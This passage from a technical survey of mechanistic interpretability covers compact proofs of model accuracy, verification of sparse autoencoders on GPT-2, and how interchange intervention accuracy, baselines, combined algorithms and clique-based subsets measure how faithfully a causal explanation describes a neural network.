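The third guarantee is that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary, which can be defined in several ways. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that combines six components by XOR and always outputs its second input, x₂. The first component holds x₂, and the second and third both hold x₁. These three form a working circuit because the two copies of x₁ cancel, and the circuit fails if any one of them is removed. But removing both copies of x₁ together leaves the first component,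 which works alone. The usual search, which removes one component at a time, can therefore stop before finding this smaller circuit.

The one-at-a-time search can't stop too early in this way if adding components never breaks a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when they certify both kinds of robustness, the region for the sources contains the region for the bases, and any two partial activation patterns can occur together. Even then, a different circuit may be smaller. To look for the smallest, they collect sets of components whose removal breaks the network and compute the fewest components needed to include at least one from each set. The smallest circuit can't have fewer components than this, and in some runs the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of that size.

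### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A verifier does not need to understand how a network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether such understanding makes proofs shorter. They seek a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all its inputs, and they measure a proof's length by the arithmetic needed to compute that bound.

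Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. Each network is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with one layer and a single *attention head*, which sets how much weight each number in the input gets. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all for comparison.

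They examined the weights and found that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This explanation helps because the head's output is a weighted average. For example, the correct answer for the input (5, 17, 40, 12) is 40. If the network is right on (5, 5, 40, 12) and (17, 17, 40, 12), along with a few similar inputs, it must also be right when 5 and 17 both appear. A proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the worst order for these numbers, so it doesn't have to check each order separately.

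Gross and colleagues call this proof *cubic* because the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of possible values. For inputs of 20 numbers, checking every case would take about 10³⁶ runs, while the proof would take on the order of 10⁸ steps by the cubic formula.

A *sub-cubic* proof saves more work by not examining every combination of three numbers. Among numbers well below the largest, it assumes that the most harmful one is present.

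| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping terms | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the accuracy that the proof can establish changes. A proof that takes little compute counts an input as wrong unless it can show that the network gets that input right, so every simplification lowers the proven accuracy. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts of the network to their most harmful values, whereas resample ablation uses values from other inputs.

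The last two rows differ by one step that uses the explanation. Suppose one term is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, and another is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0, because the minimums occur at different values of y. Moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking minimums recovers the 10. A researcher has to know which parts are predictable, and using this knowledge doubles the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

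Because the calculation is valid for any weights, a wrong explanation makes the bound low but still true. The bound could therefore be used to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced it. Gross and colleagues found some support for this using several proofs that treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each number. At a fixed proof length, networks that fit this description more closely got tighter bounds, though for the proof with the clearest trend, the fit explained only about 41% of the variation.

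However, the proof only covers the network's outputs. A high bound from a short proof is evidence that the explanation describes the network's structure, but it doesn't guarantee that every interchange intervention would succeed.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is that small errors accumulate. The attention pattern is the product of several matrices, each of which has a simple approximation with a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy bound useless. The errors mostly don't combine this way in the actual networks, but the researchers had no short proof of that. They suggest that a short proof may often not exist, and that future work might settle for arguments about typical errors.

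### How large a model and region the guarantees cover

The networks that Gross and colleagues studied have 8,320 weights each, compared with over 100 million in the smallest GPT-2. Later papers by Yip and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues apply compact proofs to other small networks. Wu and colleagues studied networks that learn group operations (rules for combining elements, such as addition on a clock face) and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

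A person had to write each of these proofs for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes generating them automatically from a *crosscoder*, a separate model trained to describe the activations of several layers with one shared list of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error so far by the largest factor by which the layer could increase it, then adds the crosscoder's error at that layer. If every layer could double an error, the proof would multiply the initial error by 4,096 over twelve layers.

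On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, this gave a meaningful bound within a single layer's multi-layer perceptron but none for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron. Adding a penalty for this during the crosscoder's training raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced activations almost as well. That should make tighter bounds easier to obtain, but there is still no meaningful bound for the whole model.

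In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply verification to parts of GPT-2. They study two kinds of model trained to stand in for parts of a language model. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a layer's activations using a few active features from a long list, and a *transcoder* imitates the layer's multi-layer perceptron in the same way. Ladner and Althoff certify the largest gap between the stand-in and the original over a continuous region around a sentence. The region is meant to include versions of the sentence with words replaced by synonyms.

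At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier certifies that the autoencoder's typical error is less than 1 in every coordinate. This is a weak guarantee, since replacing words with synonyms can change GPT-2's own activations by a similar amount. The certified bound is larger in later layers. The verifier is not the only cause, because direct searches for bad cases also find larger errors there. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with verification in mind cut the certified bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features for a sentence were guaranteed to stay among the most active throughout the region.

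These certificates cover one layer at a time. The full model is too large for the verifier to follow a region containing all the synonym versions of a sentence through the whole network, and the bounds become too loose. Ladner and Althoff instead run a set of altered sentences and build each layer's region around the activations they observe. The proof covers every point in that region, but the region's location depends on which sentences they ran. The layer proofs can be joined into a single proof only if each layer's region contains everything the previous layer can produce. At layer 6 the region is still about five times too small, so there is no certificate for the whole of GPT-2, even for the synonyms of one sentence.

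## How an all-or-nothing claim becomes a score

Researchers who can't run every swap or prove that every swap would succeed can still check whether the exact claim holds on the swaps they run. In a trained network it usually doesn't, so they need to measure how close the claim comes to holding.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that high-level models in science are generally only approximate, so it is more useful to ask how large a model's errors are than whether it has any. Their example is the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful for understanding and controlling them.

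The usual score for neural networks is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) describes it as a graded measure of *faithfulness*, or how accurately an explanation reflects what goes on inside the network. But IIA is one of many measures, and a different one can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same network.

### The choices behind a score

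In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define a general graded relation called *approximate transformation*. It has four parts, which the researcher has to fill in:

- a similarity function, Sim, which compares the network's state after an intervention with the algorithm's state after the matching one
- a probability distribution, P, over the interventions to test
- a statistic, S, such as the mean, which turns all the similarities into one number
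- a cutoff, η, which that number has to exceed

Let I be an intervention on the network N, and ω(I) the matching intervention on the high-level model H. Let τ be the translation from the network's state to values of the algorithm's variables. The score is then

**S[ Sim( τ(N after I), H after ω(I) ) ], with I drawn from P.**

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two simple models. The low-level model adds any two whole numbers, and the high-level model adds only multiples of 10. The translation rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. The models agree on 12 + 25, because 37 rounds down to 30 and 10 + 20 is also 30. They disagree on 17 + 25, because 42 rounds down to 40 but 10 + 20 is still 30. The high-level model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. The average error is therefore 4.5, as Geiger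 and colleagues report.

The same two models get other scores if the researcher fills in the parts differently. The share of exact matches is 55%, and the largest error is 10. Someone who needs a rough total for sums in the thousands could accept any of these scores. The high-level model is useless for adding two single-digit numbers because it rounds both to 0.

(The example also shows that the direction of the comparison depends on Sim. Geiger and colleagues call Sim a "distance", but they count a score *above* the cutoff as a success. That works for a measure of agreement. With a measure of error, such as the 4.5 here, the score has to stay below the cutoff.)

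IIA sets Sim to 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 if they don't, and uses the mean as the statistic. In the 2022 formula, every ordered pair of inputs is equally likely. The later definition in *Causal Abstraction* allows any distribution over interchange interventions, so "an IIA of 90%" is incomplete until the researcher states how likely each swap was to be tested. Researchers also have to choose what counts as the same output. *PLOT* uses a task-dependent notion of agreement, which could, for instance, count "7" and "seven" as the same answer.

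An exact match ignores how close the network came. Most networks compute a raw score for each possible answer and choose the answer with the highest, so a researcher can also compare the raw scores, provided that the high-level model has them too. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on replacing parts of a network with simpler ones, proves a link between the two kinds of comparison. Suppose that after a swap the original network gives "yes" 5.0 and "no" 3.0, a margin of 2.0. If each of the reduced model's raw scores is within 0.9 of the original, its "yes" gets at least 4.1 and its "no" at most 3.9, so the answer can't change. In general, for any tolerance ε,

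**share of different answers ≤ share with a margin of 2ε or less + share with a raw score off by more than ε.**

If the two shares on the right are 4% and 3%, the IIA is at least 93%. Even small errors in the raw scores can change the output when the margins are as small as the first AND network's 0.05 on (T, T). More generally, Beckers and colleagues point out that the distance between two low-level states may be unrelated to the distance between the high-level states they represent.

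The definition of approximate transformation also covers measures that don't depend on the network's internals. Geiger and colleagues show that it includes the score used by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one input. For this score, P includes only changes to the input, so a high score shows only that the simple model and the network behave alike near that input.

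### The average and the worst case

Beckers and colleagues instead define the distance between a low-level and a high-level model as the largest error that any allowed intervention produces in any circumstances. If that distance is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction of the low-level one. When α = 0, this is the exact claim. In the rounding example, α is 10.

If the maximum error is at most α, every prediction is within α of the truth, which an average can't guarantee. But a single bad intervention can make the maximum large. If Sim only records whether the outputs match, the error in each test is either 0 or 1, and one failure brings the maximum to 1. The maximum then only shows whether the all-or-nothing claim holds, so it is useful as a graded score only when errors can take intermediate values.

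Ten invented tests of the adding algorithm show how much the statistics can differ. In nine of the tests, the network gives exactly the number the algorithm predicts. In the tenth, the base is (8, 1, 4) and the source is (9, 9, 5). The algorithm predicts 18 + 4 = 22, but the network gives 13, the ordinary sum of the base, as if the swap hadn't happened. A second network misses four of its ten predictions by 1 and gets the other six exactly right.

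| Requirement | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% exact matches | 90%, accepted | 60%, rejected |
| Mean error of at most 1 | 0.9, accepted | 0.4, accepted |
| Largest error of at most 1 | 9, rejected | 1, accepted |
| Every output exact | rejected | rejected |

The first and third requirements rank the networks in opposite orders. The first network suits a researcher who wants the algorithm to be exactly right as often as possible and can tolerate an occasional large mistake. The second suits someone who can tolerate frequent small mistakes. Both networks pass on mean error, although they fail in different ways.

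Beckers and colleagues themselves think the worst case is often too strict. In their example, a room could be brought to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a model that treats the room as having one temperature would then predict badly. But real heaters don't do this, and many have a fan that spreads the warm air. They therefore introduce an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention. They average the error over these ways and over the circumstances, then take the largest average error for any high-level intervention.

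We can apply this mixture of mean and maximum to the first AND network by treating "set V₁ to true" as one intervention that any source with a true first input can carry out. Two such sources and four bases give eight tests, three of which fail. "Set V₂ to true" also fails three of its eight tests. Setting either variable to false never fails.

| Statistic | Disagreement in the AND network |
|---|---|
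| Mean over all 32 tests | 18.75% |
| Worst of the four high-level interventions | 37.5% |
| Worst single test | 100% |

For someone who wants to make an input count as true, the algorithm's predictions are wrong twice as often as they are on average. The middle row shows this, but the IIA of 81.25% does not.

The theory doesn't determine the cutoff. Geiger and colleagues reasonably argue that the right measure depends on the situation, and that for safety reasons some kinds of input might need a perfectly faithful explanation while others matter less. Anyone who chooses a cutoff of 90% therefore has to justify it by how the explanation will be used, including the consequences of a wrong prediction.

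### What a score of 90% allows a researcher to conclude

In 2022, Geiger and colleagues held that a higher IIA gives researchers more "license" to reason about the algorithm in place of the network. In 2025, Pîslar and colleagues, including Geiger, were less sure, and asked whether an explanation that passes 70% of its tests is mostly right or could be completely misleading.

How informative an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) score is depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Suppose an algorithm has an IIA of 90% over all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 inputs, so there is no sampling error. If someone draws one of those pairs at random, the algorithm has a 90% chance of correctly predicting the result of the swap.

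The chance of success for a particular input can differ greatly from the overall 90%. The failures could be spread evenly across the 1,000 inputs, or 51 inputs could fail in every swap with another input while the other 949 always succeed among themselves. The second case also gives a score of about 90%, since those 949 inputs form 949² = 900,601 of the 1,000,000 ordered pairs. But the algorithm would be wrong about every swap between one of the 51 and a different input. Li and colleagues make this criticism of IIA in general, saying that it is a useful summary but doesn't show which inputs the failures involve.

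If the researcher only wants to predict the network's output on a new input, with no swap, the relevant figure is how often the network and its causal explanation agree in ordinary runs. For the AND network that is 100%, even though its IIA is lower.

A chain of predictions is less reliable than a single one. Suppose a researcher relies on five swaps, each with a 90% chance of matching the algorithm. If the failures are independent, all five match with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. For ten swaps the figure is 35%. Failures in a real network are unlikely to be independent, since similar inputs tend to fail together. Without the independence assumption, the chance that all five match can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and for ten swaps anywhere from 0 to 90%.

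Even these limits apply only when each variable is swapped in a separate run. A score from single swaps may not hold when the researcher swaps several variables in the same run, as in the example of the AND network with a third hidden neuron. Beckers and colleagues allow interventions on any set of variables because variables sometimes act together, and then only a joint intervention reveals the difference between two models.

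So Geiger and colleagues' claim about licence holds for the average prediction of the kind tested. A higher score may still be encouraging for other predictions, but how much it helps depends on where the failures are.

### Scores that a wrong explanation can reach

A score of 90% also means little unless we know what a bad explanation would score. In the AND example, an alignment with neurons that do nothing would score 75%, because the algorithm predicts no change of output in 24 of the 32 tests. Always answering "false" would also score 75%. Such agreement is likely when one output label is common, and agreement by luck is frequent anyway when there are only two possible labels.

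Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, measured this kind of baseline in Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt tells the model to say yes only if an item costs between two given amounts, for example $1.30 and $8.55, and then gives a price. Alpaca answers correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly:

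- *Left boundary* checks whether the price is above the lower limit, and stores the result as true or false.
- *Left and right boundary* stores one such check for each limit.
- *Mid-point distance* stores the point halfway between the limits and compares the price's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- *Bracket identity* stores the two limits together as a single interval.

For each algorithm, Wu and colleagues used optimisation to rotate the hidden state so that some of its dimensions would carry the algorithm's variables. As a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) again. The random rotation scored about 50% for the two boundary algorithms and about 60% for the other two. They explain that these scores depend on how often a swap changes the correct label. If swaps seldom change it, a swap that has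 no effect on the model's output often counts as correct.

To take this into account, one can ask how far a score has risen from its baseline towards the highest level one could expect. Wu and colleagues shade their charts on a scale of this kind, with Alpaca's 85% accuracy at the top and the score for always giving the most frequent label at the bottom. (A few scores can exceed 85%, because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.) The table applies the same idea with the random rotation as the baseline:

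| Algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | at least 85% | 50% | all of it |
| Left and right boundary | at least 85% | 50% | all of it |
| Mid-point distance | about 72% | 60% | about half |
| Bracket identity | about 72% | 60% | about half |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the first two algorithms describe Alpaca accurately and the last two don't. A plain cutoff of 70% would have accepted all four. The AND network also looks much worse on the adjusted scale, because its score of 81.25% is only a quarter of the way from 75% to 100%.

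The adjustment helps with wrong explanations but doesn't detect empty ones. In Pîslar and colleagues' addition task, the trivial algorithm stores the whole sum x + y + z in one intermediate variable and copies it to the output. It therefore predicts that a swap will always produce the source's answer. If a researcher replaces the network's entire state at some layer with its state on the source, the rest of the run is the same as the source's run, so the prediction holds for any network that adds correctly, regardless of how it adds.

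A test is more informative if it replaces only part of the state. One baseline in the MIB benchmark replaces the whole hidden vector. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes this as rather crude, because a single vector is likely to carry many variables at once. Pîslar and colleagues swapped at most 256 of 4,608 dimensions, so their perfect score for the trivial algorithm showed that those 256 dimensions are enough to carry the input's whole effect on the answer, but it showed nothing about the order in which the network adds the numbers.

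### Combining several algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues measured how empty an explanation is in this sense and weighed that against its score. No algorithm with a real intermediate step fitted the middle layers perfectly, so they concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. They proposed explaining it with a *combined* model, which switches between algorithms depending on the input.

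One illustration divides the inputs by the size of x. If x is at most 3, the model adds x and y first. If x is from 4 to 6, it adds y and z first, and if x is above 6, it adds x, y and z at once. Each algorithm has its own intermediate variable, which is empty for inputs that belong to another algorithm.

The *strength* of a combined model is the share of inputs it assigns to an algorithm other than the trivial one. In the illustration, x runs from 1 to 10 and the trivial algorithm handles the four values above 6, so the strength is 60%. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives a perfect IIA but zero strength, while using one algorithm with a real intermediate step throughout gives 100% strength but usually lowers the IIA.

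In the experiments, the test results determine the division of the inputs. After running all the swaps, Pîslar and colleagues choose a minimum IIA and proceed as follows:

1. For each algorithm, a program ranks the inputs by how many of their swaps succeed.
2. It adds inputs to a group in that order for as long as the group meets the minimum.
3. It keeps the largest group that any algorithm has produced, and removes those inputs from the pool.
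4. It repeats the process with the remaining inputs. Whatever no algorithm can explain goes to the trivial one.

This search is greedy, so it may miss a better division. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues measured partial success by the largest set of examples on which every swap succeeds. Pîslar and colleagues consider that too rigid, since a single failed swap counts as a total failure. They report results for minimum success rates of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%.

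In layer 7 of the adding network, combined models covered more inputs than single algorithms when the minimum was 90% or higher. In layer 10 of the network that evaluates logic expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", single algorithms explained at most about half of the 64 inputs with a perfect IIA. Several combinations explained 75%, and one explained 88%.

When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the minimum to 80%, every candidate, single algorithm or combination, covered all 64 inputs. A researcher using the 80% cutoff could have tested any one of the single algorithms, seen it pass and stopped. The higher minimums showed that each single algorithm was exactly right for only some of the inputs.

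The combined models have limits of their own. The program applies the minimum only to swaps within a group, so it doesn't check swaps whose base and source belong to different groups. With two groups of 500 inputs, that would leave out half of the million ordered pairs. The program also accepts a swap that succeeds because the algorithm predicts no change, so a group can look well explained when few of its swaps could have failed. Finally, a group made up of whichever inputs passed need not follow any rule, unlike the division by the size of x. This hardly matters for the 64 logic inputs, because the list is complete. On a task with too many inputs to list, a researcher would need a way to tell which algorithm applies to an untested input.

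## Claims that hold only on a subset of the examples

A researcher can look for the largest set of examples on which an algorithm is always right, instead of measuring how often it is right across all the examples. The groups of inputs in a combined model are a looser version of this older idea.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, applied this idea to a BERT model that had learned how "not" affects an inference. If a girl is holding flowers, she is holding plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the inference, so if she is not holding plants, she is not holding flowers. Their dataset, MoNLI, contains 2,678 examples, each a pair of sentences that differ in one word. The task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first.

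A two-step algorithm solves every example. It first works out whether the inference would hold without negation and stores the answer in a variable called *lexrel*. It then reverses that answer if the sentences contain "not".

Suppose the base example goes from "The three children are not holding plants" to "The three children are not holding flowers". Plants needn't be flowers, so lexrel is "doesn't follow", and "not" reverses this to "follows". The source goes from "A girl is holding flowers" to "A girl is holding plants", where lexrel is "follows". If the algorithm runs on the base with the source's lexrel, "not" reverses "follows" to "doesn't follow". So if BERT stores lexrel at the tested location and uses it as the algorithm does, making the same swap there should change BERT's answer on the base too.

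### From successful pairs to a clique

To get from single swaps to a subset, treat each example as a point in a graph. Join two examples if the swap succeeds in both orders, with each example serving once as the base and once as the source. A *clique* is a set of points in which every two are joined. For the variable being tested, the exact claim then holds without exception on the examples in the clique. (Each example must also pass the swap with itself, which only requires the network to answer it correctly.)

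The first AND network is small enough to draw the whole graph. These are the results for V₁, the truth value of the first input:

| Pair of inputs | Swaps that succeed | Joined? |
|---|---|---|
| (T, T) and (T, F) | one of two | no |
| (T, T) and (F, T) | one of two | no |
| (T, F) and (F, T) | one of two | no |
| (T, T) and (F, F) | both | yes |
| (T, F) and (F, F) | both | yes |
| (F, T) and (F, F) | both | yes |

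Every joined pair includes (F, F), so the largest clique contains only two of the four inputs, even though the IIA is 81.25%.

Finding the largest clique in a graph is like finding the largest group of people who all know one another, and no known method does it quickly on every graph. Geiger and colleagues used a greedy search in 2020, which returns a clique but may miss a larger one, so it can understate how much of the data an algorithm fits.

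They found cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. For comparison, they considered a random graph in which each pair has a 50% chance of being joined. If such a graph has 2,678 points, the expected number of 20-member cliques is about one ten-millionth, so coin-flip results can't explain a clique of 98.

But 50% is a low baseline if swaps often succeed for uninteresting reasons, and the clique size expected by chance depends heavily on this figure. If about 92% of pairs were joined at random, we would expect to find a clique of 98. Clique size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of pairs are joined, just as an IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline. The largest clique also covers less than 4% of the dataset, which fits the claim in the paper's title that the model "partially" embeds the theory.

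### The 2021 study of language inference

Geiger and colleagues (2021) developed this method on a harder task, in which both the subject and the object of a sentence can have a quantifier, such as "every" or "some". The proposed algorithm is a tree. It compares corresponding words in each example's two sentences, combines the results for each phrase, and then combines those into an answer for the whole sentences. Each intermediate result is a variable that the network might store somewhere.

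The million swaps at each location used 1,000 examples, all of which the network had labelled correctly. Among these examples, the researchers looked for the largest clique containing at least one *impactful* intervention, meaning one that changes the high-level model's output.

The adding network with an unused first neuron shows why this condition is necessary. Swapping that neuron never changes the output, so two inputs are joined only if they have the same partial sum x + y. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and the third digit can take ten values, so the inputs with x + y = 9 form a clique of 100, a tenth of all 1,000 inputs, even though the neuron is unused. None of the swaps in the clique is impactful, so the condition rules the clique out.

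Requiring at least one impactful swap also rules out two of the three joined pairs in the AND network. Swapping V₁ between (F, F) and (T, F), or between (F, F) and (F, T), always leaves the algorithm's answer at false. Only the clique of (T, T) and (F, F) qualifies. Still, this is a weak requirement for a large clique, because the algorithm might predict no change for all its other swaps.

The study compared a BERT-based model with one simpler baseline, an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word. The BERT-based model realised parts of the algorithm's causal structure, while the LSTM showed no such structure. This contrast is more informative than clique size alone, because searching for the largest clique favours subsets that fit by chance, and chance alone did not produce the same result when the researchers searched in the LSTM.

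Each variable has its own graph, so a set of examples that forms a clique for one variable may not form one for another. The whole algorithm holds on a subset only if the same examples pass for every variable and also pass when several variables are swapped at once. A clique built from single swaps doesn't test whether the examples pass when several variables are swapped together.

### Two networks with the same IIA

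Clique size can separate two kinds of failure that IIA treats alike. The figures here are our own arithmetic, not experimental results.

In the earlier example with an IIA of 90%, 51 of the 1,000 inputs failed in every swap with another input, while every swap among the other 949 succeeded. Those 949 inputs form a clique, so the algorithm holds exactly on about 95% of the examples.

Now suppose instead that every ordered swap between different inputs has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. The IIA is again about 90%. Two inputs are joined only if both orders succeed, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A set of k inputs contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and all of them have to be joined. Write C(1000, k) for the number of ways to choose k inputs from 1,000. Then

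**expected number of cliques of size k = C(1000, k) × 0.81^(k(k − 1)/2).**

| Size of clique | Pairs that must be joined | Expected number of such cliques |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 741 | about 360 |
| 40 | 780 | about 2.3 |
| 41 | 820 | about 0.012 |

Any larger clique contains a clique of 41, so the chance of finding one with more than 40 members is at most about 1.2%. The largest clique therefore probably has 39 or 40 members, about 4% of the inputs. (Mathematicians call this a *first-moment* estimate, because it uses only the expected number of cliques.)

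The difference between 949 and 40 affects what a researcher should do next. In the first network, the 51 bad inputs may have something in common, and finding it could lead to a better algorithm or a clear statement of where this one applies. In the second network, there is no such pattern to find, because the clique of 40 consists of inputs that happened to avoid failures, and another run of the random process would produce a different set.

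In the middle layers of Pîslar and colleagues' adding network, x + y fitted best of the three partial sums, but not perfectly. They think it fitted best because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can see x but not z when it processes y. The imperfect fit led them to combined models, in which the network computes different quantities for different inputs. But scattered failures could explain the imperfect fit just as easily. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher has to check whether the successful swaps concentrate in large groups of inputs.

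### Choosing the subset by its results

The main danger of this method is that the search chooses examples because their swaps succeed, so those successes are not independent evidence for the algorithm. In the clique of 40, all 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered choices of base and source give successful swaps. Someone who saw only these results would estimate a 100% success rate, although the process that produced them fails 10% of the time.

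A new input would reveal the difference between the two networks. In the first, it has about a 95% chance of being joined to every member of the clique, if bad inputs are as common among new inputs as in the sample. In the second, the chance of it being joined to all 40 members is 0.81⁴⁰, or about one in 4,600.

Even a large and genuine clique is just a list of examples, with no rule for deciding whether a new input belongs to it. A researcher therefore can't tell whether to trust the algorithm on an untested sentence. Li and colleagues did find such a rule in their study of "(A and B) or C", because their groups matched whether A and B were both true. Anyone can check this for a new input without running a swap. A clique of 300 sentences with no recognisable common property would be much less useful than a smaller one that contained, say, all the sentences without "not".

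Using only examples that the network answers correctly narrows the claim further. A wrongly answered example can't belong to any clique, because swapping it with itself reproduces the wrong answer. Leaving such examples out therefore doesn't change the largest clique, but it does make that clique a larger share of the sample. Suppose a network answers 80% of examples correctly, so a researcher must draw about 1,250 to get 1,000 correct ones. A clique of 400 is then 40% of the examples tested but only 32% of those drawn.

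It makes sense to test the explanation only on examples the network gets right, because the proposed algorithm always gives the right answer and so can't explain a mistake. Including mistakes would also confuse how accurate the network is with how it gets its correct answers. But the resulting explanation covers only the successes, and someone checking a network for safety may mostly want to understand its errors.

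Researchers also introduce selection when they try many locations and report the one with the largest clique. If failures are scattered, this makes little difference. Searching 100 independent locations in the second network would raise the expected number of cliques of 41 examples from 0.012 to about 1.2, so the largest clique at the best location would be only an example or two larger than at a typical one. But failures in real networks are not scattered like this. For instance, a location might respond to one particular noun, and swaps among sentences with that noun might then succeed for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The more locations researchers try, the more likely they are to find one where swaps succeed within a large family of similar examples.

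A clique is useful because it supports a definite claim. If ten predictions are all single swaps within a clique, all ten match, whereas an IIA of 90% doesn't determine how often a chain of ten predictions will hold. Researchers also know where to look for exceptions to the clique claim, and one counterexample inside the stated domain refutes it. A single failed swap is only weak evidence against an average of 90%, because that average implies some failures without specifying where they occur.

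This advantage is small, though, while the domain is only a list, because the researcher has already run every swap the claim covers and could look up the results. The exact claim becomes useful once someone can describe its domain in a way that includes untested examples.

### Whether agreement on a subset identifies the algorithm

Even if a researcher finds such a description and the algorithm passes every swap within it, the network might still work in a different way. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, argues this with a causal model that has two inputs, one that causes the output and one that is irrelevant. The post considers only cases in which the two inputs are equal.

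A minimal version of the puzzle has inputs x₁ and x₂, an intermediate variable a that copies x₁, and an output that copies a. Nothing uses x₂. The proposed algorithm copies its single input to an intermediate variable and then to the output. Suppose the alignment matches the algorithm's input to x₂.

The algorithm predicts the output correctly on (0, 0) and (1, 1). If an experimenter sets a to 0 or 1, the output takes the same value, as the algorithm predicts. The abstraction passes every test of the intermediate variable, even though it has the wrong input as the cause. This error appears only on an input such as (0, 1), where the algorithm predicts 1 and the model outputs 0.

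The AND network has the same problem. On its one qualifying clique, (T, T) and (F, F), the two inputs are always equal. The claim that h₁ carries the first input and h₂ the second passes all eight swaps, but so does the reverse claim, even though h₁ gives the first input nine times as much weight as the second. We can't tell from perfect agreement on the clique which input each neuron represents. A single ordinary run on (T, F) would help, because h₁ is 0.45 there and h₂ is 0.05.

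The post rejects the view that the algorithm is a valid abstraction whenever the inputs are equal, even though the two models then give the same outputs. It argues that interpretability should reveal how a network computes its answers and help researchers predict what it will do on new inputs, and an explanation that names the wrong cause does neither.

A commenter suggests that explanations should state the condition under which they hold, in this case x₁ = x₂. Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on adversarial ones, and the commenter wants to be able to describe the typical behaviour. The post's author replies that adding the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

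Both seem right, because they want the explanation for different purposes. The condition is enough for predicting the network on inputs where x₁ = x₂, but not for deciding which input to change to alter the output, since changing one input alone breaks the condition. The puzzle also depends on testing only the intermediate variable. Swapping x₂ by itself would expose the error immediately, but it would create the unequal inputs that the restriction excludes.

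BERT's results on MoNLI are a real example of this. Before Geiger and colleagues trained it on examples with "not", BERT was right on 94.4% of the examples without negation and 2.2% of those with it. Its answers on the examples without negation fit the two-step algorithm well, but they fit an algorithm that ignores "not" equally well. The negated examples show that the algorithm that ignores "not" describes BERT better. After further training on negated examples, BERT was right on 90.0% of negated test examples, even though the words that differed between the two sentences in each test example had not appeared in the negated training examples.

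These figures are for ordinary outputs, but the same limit applies to swaps. Among examples without "not", the algorithms with and without the reversal step make the same prediction for every swap of lexrel. A clique drawn only from those examples would support both algorithms equally, however large it was. To tell them apart, a researcher has to include examples on which their predictions differ.

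No finite list of examples can rule out every alternative. Another exchange under the post gives a general construction. For any model that an algorithm describes correctly on n inputs, one can build a second model that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on one more. Every test on the original inputs gives the same result for both models, but the algorithm is wrong about the second model on the extra input. The author finds this unsurprising and thinks researchers should put more effort into working out which assumptions about networks would exclude such cases.

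## How much a finite sample of interventions can establish

A sample of swaps can show how often an algorithm's predictions are correct, though it can't single out one algorithm. For a fixed intervention distribution, the *true score* is the IIA a researcher would find by running every swap and weighting each by its probability. In practice, they see only the score on the swaps they draw, which may be higher or lower.

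One failed swap refutes the exact claim, while successes don't prove it until the researcher has run every swap. Six of the 32 tests fail in the first AND network, but five different tests chosen at random all pass with probability

**26/32 × 25/31 × 24/30 × 23/29 × 22/28 ≈ 33%.**

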